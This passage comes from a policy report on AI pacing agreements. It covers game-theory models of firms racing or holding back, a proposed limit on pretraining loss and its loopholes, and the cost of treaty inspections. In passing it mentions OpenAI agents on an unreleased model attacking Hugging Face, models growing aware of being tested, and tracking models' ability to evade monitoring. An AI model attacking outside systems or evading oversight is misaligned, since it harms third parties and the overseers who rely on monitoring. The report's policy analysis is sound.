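Fudenberg and Koh mention a third group of critics, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms' profits. A cap on frontier capability would by itself do the opposite, since it would hold the leaders back while smaller rivals catch up. Audits and paperwork that cost a small company as much as a large one are more likely to protect established firms.

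### When companies would hold back without a law

Sacks's objection raises the question of why companies that all want to go slower don't do so. Fudenberg and Koh use a game to offer an answer for two firms that care only about profit.

Risk again depends on how far the frontier is above a rising safety threshold, whose speed g is a fraction of a racing firm's. A firm's profit at any moment is

e^(αA − βB)

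where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. A firm therefore gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

Suppose the two firms are tied and exactly at the threshold. If both move at the threshold's speed, profits grow at the rate g(α − β) and nothing can go wrong. If both race, profits grow at the rate α − β, but a disaster can strike at any time. With a constant hazard λ above the threshold, racing is more profitable for both when

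λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

because the extra growth then outweighs the danger. Below this first cutoff, neither firm would keep to a joint slow pace, since either could do better by racing whatever the other did.

A second cutoff comes from the case where the leader's rival always races. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, its profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)α, but it avoids the hazard until the rival arrives. When λ exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader does better by slowing down for a while, even though its rival never does. If the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant rate at which racing would be worth the same as under the varying hazard.

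The table uses their values of α = 2 and β = 1 for two speeds of safety progress. The hazards are per unit of time in the model, which has no fixed length in months.

| Effective hazard if g = 0.5 | Effective hazard if g = 0.9 | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects |
| Above 1 | Above 0.2 | Pacing, but not a race in which both firms always go flat out |

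Faster safety progress therefore makes restraint possible at much lower levels of danger. Patience has the same effect when the hazard rises with distance, because a patient firm cares more about the greater dangers later in the race.

In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races. The firm ahead advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, possibly zero, and then waits until the threshold or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level at the threshold, both move at the threshold's speed. The follower's racing does no harm in this model and even helps to keep the leader waiting, since the leader would find waiting less attractive if the follower were slower.

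In the middle region, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do. In one example, the leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, the follower has 0.10, and g is 0.5. If the follower will join in pacing once it catches up, the leader slows down and both stay safe permanently. If the follower will keep racing regardless, the leader gets 0.3396 from slowing down until the follower catches up and 0.3448 from racing at once, so it races even though the gain is only 1.5 percent.

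In the middle region, Sacks is right that both firms are free to slow down. Both would be better off if they did, but they may race anyway. A public agreement could help just by changing what each firm expects of the other. In the low-risk region, an agreement wouldn't hold without enforcement. Society might still want one, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, not everyone else's losses.

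Nobody has measured these quantities for real companies. The public support for pacing and the training halts at OpenAI suggest that leaders don't consider the danger negligible, but both require less sacrifice than keeping a limit for years.

Waiting too long can also rule out restraint. In the model, if the frontier is already far above the threshold, pausing would bring a long period of danger and lost growth before safety catches up, so the leader prefers to race forever.

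### Hidden models make restraint harder

Firms in the basic game see each other's capabilities immediately. To represent unreleased models, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay L between finishing a model and deploying it, during which the firm's rival can't see the model.

Each firm now paces until it sees its rival breach the limit, and races from then on. A firm that cheats can race undetected for a time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival can then match its speed but can never close the gap. Cheating therefore becomes more tempting as the detection delay grows.

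In the middle region, pacing holds only up to a maximum delay. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the formula gives a maximum of 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 units at a hazard of 0.9. One unit is the time a racing firm needs to multiply its profits by about seven while its rival does not advance. In the high-risk region, pacing holds for any delay because the danger alone deters cheating.

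The model probably understates the problem because it assumes that only deployed AI models can cause a disaster. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a research model that no customer had used.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing evaluators such as METR inside the companies as a remedy. If evaluators report an internal model's capability as soon as it exists, the delay shrinks towards zero. Anthropic proposes that they also track how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well staff can oversee its agents and intervene, and how it divides its compute. A company that secretly broke a limit would probably have to move compute back to capability research, which evaluators with this access could notice.

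Openness between leaders can also help the followers outside the agreement. The same worry led Anthropic to redact METR's evidence. Leaders can avoid some of this problem, because a rival checking whether Anthropic is keeping a promise needs to know how capable the hidden model is, not how Anthropic built it.

### A common limit on pretraining loss

A shared limit needs a shared measure. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one based on pretraining loss.

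A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave the correct next token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

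Pachocki thinks most surprising new capabilities come from getting better at this prediction, and expects more of them when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't predict in the post what they will be. Pachocki also expects today's methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well and models to become more aware of being tested. Developers would therefore agree not to go below a certain loss until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A further limit and milestone would follow.

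The companies' loss figures are not yet comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits words into many more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If a model's total loss on a word is 1.4, its loss per token is 1.4 when the word is one token and 0.7 when it is two. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, provided both companies used the same text.

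Kaplan welcomed the proposal but saw three drawbacks in relying on loss. The main one, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), is that loss does not reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

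Kaplan also warns that a company could avoid the limit with almost no sacrifice by changing its training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

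Writing for the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of cheating a perplexity limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model trained never to write the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would spot this, but might struggle with a company that changed its training objective and claimed a good technical reason. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as a first standard that companies could improve later. They think a third party could fairly easily build a common test text.

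They worry more about what post-training can do with existing base models. It might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter systems without breaking the limit.

### How fast followers would close in under a cap

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much a cap on loss would slow progress. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast as those at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If leading companies are similar, a cap would at most halve their speed. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to them, particularly if a cap led them to put all their effort into post-training.

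Suppose the leaders slow to 52 percent while followers outside the cap face no limit. In the earlier example, the leaders start six points ahead and each side gains one point a month. The outcome depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from their own research rather than copying. The table applies Gan's simple equation for the gap.

| Share of followers' progress from their own research | Lead after one year | Later |
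|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 points | Settles at 2.4 points |
| 50% | 2.4 points | Settles at 0.2 points |
| 60% | 2.0 points | Followers overtake after 27 months |
| 100% | 0.2 points | Followers overtake after 12.5 months |

The leaders keep some lead indefinitely if the share is below 52 percent. Gan calibrates it at about 20 percent, but there are reasons to think it is higher. Even at 20 percent, the leaders lose about half their lead in the first year, so they could pause for much less time in an emergency.

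These figures may be too favorable to the leaders, because researchers can keep finding better training methods that a cap stops them from using. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also raised this problem. Larsen and colleagues warn that these unused methods could leak or be stolen, and that a follower outside the agreement could then apply them in full. A leader that left the agreement could also use them to jump ahead. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms as well. Other limits also create stockpiles. A company that moves compute out of capability research can move the chips back, and one that delays releases holds finished models it has not yet released.

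A loss limit has the advantage that outsiders could check whether an open-weight follower had crossed it, since Ivanov could measure such models' perplexity without asking the developers. But they could check only after the follower had published the weights.

### What inspectors in a treaty would have to achieve

A treaty with China would bring the most important outside followers under the limit. In Plan A, the United States and China pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and resume it in 2040. Each side declares its chips, inspectors count them and audit the data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters. Gan asks when both countries would keep such a bargain voluntarily.

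In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances without a response gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. These values come from assumptions about survival, control over the outcome and costs. Survival is worth 1, full control is worth another 4, and an even race gives each side half of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, and pausing costs 0.2, so cooperation is worth

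(1 − 0.10)(1 + ½ × 4) − 0.2 = 2.5

With a 40 percent risk and a cost of 0.8, a race is worth 1.0.

Without inspections each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. With them, a country caught in time falls back to the race value of 1.0, because its rival restarts. If q is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when

1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5

which requires q to be at least 32 percent. Inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat, but they do need to catch it before it reaches the other side's frozen frontier.

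During a pause, both countries keep installing chips, which leaves inspectors less time to find a breach and makes inspections more expensive. Each country gains 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for inspections.

| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must find a breach | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
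| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. After that, neither country gains enough from the treaty to justify the price of the inspections it depends on. Halving that price extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the treaty from starting. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

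Safety research can also prolong a treaty. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month joint pause, the risk of catastrophe is about a third lower if the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader and inspectors can verify this. Applying the same reduction to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the value of cooperation to about 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both sides will do more to prevent it. The treaty lasts until month 25.5, still less than half of Plan A's five years.

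The dates come from invented values and costs, so they aren't forecasts. The more reliable finding is that inspections that are adequate when a treaty begins can become inadequate later, even if everyone complies. Gan finds that faster growth in compute shortens the treaty considerably. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. A ban on installing more chips would limit this growth directly.

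A treaty that deters rational governments may also be less safe than it sounds. At the minimum level of inspection, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. Inspectors would have to find breaches six times as often to cut that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause, which would cost each country 5.2. Both countries would agree to that only if inspection became about 70 percent cheaper.

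The game's risks are also much milder than those in Gan's own scenario, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and a 36-month joint pause carries 2.3 percent. With those figures, a leader that discovered a breach early would rather keep waiting than start a race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Safety research makes a race less deadly over time, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation holds only from then until month 10.4.

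A treaty between nearly equal rivals ends even sooner. If they start level and a 12-month lead is decisive, it lasts until month 12.4 with the original values. If a six-month lead is decisive, it can't begin. Agreements between leading American companies could face the same problem, since several are only a few months apart. However, embedded evaluators might monitor companies more cheaply than inspectors can monitor a foreign state.

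Gan doesn't model a third developer outside the treaty. If that developer's compute kept growing, its catch-up time would shrink in the same way, and the signatories would have to admit it to the treaty or restart before it caught up.
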